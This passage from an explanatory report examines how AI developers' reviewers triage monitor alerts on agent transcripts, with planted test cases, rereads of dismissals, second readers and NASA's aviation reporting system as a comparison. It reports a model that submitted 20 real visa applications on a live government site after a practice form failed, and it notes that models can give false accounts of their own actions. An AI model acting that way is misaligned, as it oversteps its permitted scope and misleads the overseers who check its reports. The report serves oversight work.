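A team needs many more tests to show that misses are rare. If the true miss rate is 1%, the team has a 0.99ⁿ chance of catching all of n planted cases. That chance falls below 5% at n = 299, so a team needs about 300 catches without a miss to be 95% confident that its miss rate is below 1%. If it misses one case, it needs about 473 cases for the same confidence.

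Transcript reviewers would take a long time to see that many. The nine-person team does 48 reviews a day, counting second reviews. If one in 30 is a planted case, the team sees 50 in about six weeks and 300 in about nine months. An individual reviewer gets one roughly every six working days and would need more than two years to reach 100, whereas the airport's screeners averaged 345 in six months. A small intake team can therefore use planted cases to measure its performance as a team, but not to rank its members.

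Where the developer inserts a test case determines what it measures. A case added directly to the reviewers' queue measures only their judgement, while a transcript planted before the monitor runs also tests whether the monitor flags it and whether reviewers get to it in time. If staff act in time on 38 of 50 such transcripts, the estimated success rate for all three steps together is 76%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 62% to 87%.

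### Reading dismissed cases again

Planted cases show how reviewers handle problems the developer has already thought of. A second reviewer can find real mistakes by rereading a random sample of dismissed cases without knowing why the first reviewer closed them.

The rarity of serious cases again makes checking difficult. At 40 alerts a day, the team receives about 10,000 a year, of which about 79 are serious if the rate is one in 126. Even if reviewers had dismissed all 79, someone who reread 300 dismissals would have a 9% chance of finding no mistakes. Finding none is therefore less reassuring than it would be if serious cases were common.

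If they had dismissed 16 of the 79, or about 20%, a random sample would need nearly 1,900 cases to have a 95% chance of including at least one of those 16. Rereading that sample would take about 1,400 hours.

A developer can improve its chance of finding wrong dismissals by sampling more heavily where they are likely. Suppose 60% of them are among the tenth of dismissed cases with the highest monitor scores. Reviewing 150 cases from that tenth and 150 from the rest would find about 1.5 mistakes on average, compared with 0.5 for 300 chosen at random. To estimate the total number of wrong dismissals, the developer then has to weight the two groups differently, because each sampled case from the high-scoring tenth represents about seven dismissals and each of the others represents 60. The 150 lower-scoring cases are still worth reading because the monitor may have given a low score to a problem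 it can't recognize.

Rereading can also miss errors when a transcript contains a model's false account of its own actions, because both readers may believe it. A few of the rereads should therefore include fresh evidence, such as network records.

### Second readers, shift limits and written reasons

Of the other common measures, second readers have the strongest evidence. The MASAI randomised trial of breast screening reserved second readings for the riskiest cases and had good results. But it also tested the software's marks on the images, so the results can't be attributed to the change in second readings alone.

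Choosing which dismissals to reread matters for transcripts too. Suppose reviewers catch 80% of serious cases, second readers are equally good, and their errors are independent. Rereading a random 20% of dismissals would raise sensitivity to only 83%. If the 20% with the highest monitor scores contained 60% of the wrong dismissals, rereading those would raise it to about 90%. The gain would be smaller if both readers often made the same mistakes or the second deferred to the first.

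Shift limits and rotation are standard practice at airports. The screeners whom Buser and colleagues studied changed position about every 20 minutes, and *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* includes a four-month field study of time on task. A screener looks at a new bag every few seconds, but a 45-minute transcript review would not fit into a 20-minute turn. Frequent rotation makes more sense for people who watch agents live. For people who read finished transcripts, the Swedish study of nurses gives little reason to end an ordinary working day early.

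Rotating reviewers between kinds of cases over weeks could relieve the monotony that contributes to burnout in security teams, and it might have helped the vehicle-defect screener who noted only problems in his own area. Nobody appears to have tested this in a trial, and newly rotated reviewers will be slower at first.

The case for writing down reasons for dismissal also rests mainly on practice. Written reasons help a later reader find out why someone closed a case, which nobody could do with the vehicle-safety panel's 2007 decision because the panel recorded no reasons. But they are a poor guide to whether the decision was right, since the security analysts could rarely justify their correct answers. Writing reasons for 40 dismissals a day at five minutes each takes more than three hours, or most of one reviewer's available time.

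A reason that someone can check is more useful than a paragraph of explanation. For a port sweep during a hacking test, the reviewer could record every target's address and the document that permits the sweep. Anthropic's tighter criteria for dismissing flags might work similarly, but the company has not published results.

### Separate routes and reserved time

No trial supports a separate route for suspected alignment failures. The argument for one is that long investigations cause delays and that staff have, in some incidents, treated a model's misconduct as a technical fault.

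The definition in the federal practices can be used to decide what to send down such a route. NIST, NSA and CISA define a control incident as one in which an agent, without instructions from anyone, takes significant actions that compromise its operator's policies, controls or security measures. This includes incidents that affect no outsiders but excludes prompt injection, because the agent was following someone's instructions.

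One of Anthropic's cases illustrates the distinction. A model was meant to fill out a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August, Hoefer reports. The department processed none of them. A reviewer who treated this as a broken web page would have sent it to the engineers who maintain the test, while one using the federal definition would have focused on the model's decision to use the live site.

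Separate routes can also divide evidence that belongs together, as happened in vehicle safety when different staff handled engines and air bags. At least one person should read new cases across all routes. Triage staff also need permission to send a case down two routes when they cannot tell whether the fault lies in the model or the software around it.

Only simulations and sampling theory support reserving time for low-priority reports. If the nine-person team set aside 5% of its 36 hours, it could read about 600 extra reports a year. Finding nothing serious in a random 600 would give 95% confidence that fewer than 0.5% of low-priority reports are serious. Even then, 100,000 unread reports could include almost 500 serious ones.

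The team could spend part of this time on unusual reports instead of random ones, such as those least similar to anything in the archive. This would give it a better chance of noticing a new kind of failure, but the team couldn't use the results to estimate how common such failures are.

### How NASA screens 400 reports a day

The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) shows how a small staff can give every report at least a brief reading. NASA has run it since 1976 for the Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates US aviation. Pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew and mechanics use it to report mistakes and hazards confidentially. Wei and Heim call it the gold standard for voluntary reporting to a body that is not a regulator. They are praising the trust it earns. Their study leaves out operational details, so the praise does not cover its triage.

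ASRS received 106,087 reports in 2023, or 408 per working day, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*. Two analysts, drawn from experienced pilots, controllers and mechanics, screen each report within five working days. They assign it to broad categories, combine reports of the same event and decide which need full analysis. In a full analysis, an analyst codes the details, sometimes telephones the reporter, and removes anything that could identify them.

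If a report describes a hazard, the analysts can alert whoever is able to fix it. After one alert about confusing taxiway markings at Los Angeles airport, the airport said it would enlarge a painted "X" and move it closer to the runway.

The budget is small for this volume. NASA's 2025 *Supporting Statement* lists the contract for processing the reports at about $3 million a year, nearly all of it for labour, and gives an estimate of about 126,000 aviation reports, which works out to about $24 per report. At an assumed $90 an hour, the labour budget pays for about 15 minutes per report, including both screenings and any full analysis.

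So most reports are only screened. InvestigateWest reported in an older article that about ten part-time experts reviewed all reports within three days but fully processed only 20%. Linda Connell, the system's director at the time, said its funding had been flat since 1997 and that "we could do more if we had more".

Judging by NASA's figures, the number of alerts seems not to have kept up with the number of reports. The system issued about 5,900 alerts from 1976 to 2013 and about 1,560 from 2014 to 2023, if each alert in its ten-year table has one subject. Both periods average about 156 alerts a year, although annual reports roughly tripled. Analysts may have had time for only so many alerts, or the additional reports may mostly have described minor or known problems. Airlines now forward about 85% of all reports from their own systems. The annual number of alerts does vary, however. General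 Aviation News' *More than 100,000 NASA reports expected to be filed in 2023* (2023) gave an expected total of 243 for that year.

The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) would be hard to audit by rereading the reports it set aside. It keeps basic data on every report, but according to Flight Safety Foundation, this screening dataset leaves out the reporter's narrative. Analysts choose subjectively which narratives go into the full database, and NASA destroys the original reports to protect the people who sent them. If a pattern emerges years later, nobody can search the unselected narratives for early signs of it. An AI developer that can protect its reporters in some other way should keep the full text of the reports it dismisses.

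ASRS is also the best-known example of feedback to reporters. It returns part of each report as proof of receipt and publishes lessons from selected reports in a monthly newsletter, which gets more than 1.5 million reads a year according to NASA's *CALLBACK* (2026). Monthly intake has grown from about 400 reports in the early days to 8,841 in 2023, but this is weak evidence that feedback encourages reporting, because pilots have a stronger reason to report. The regulator waives penalties for many unintentional violations if the person involved reports within ten days.
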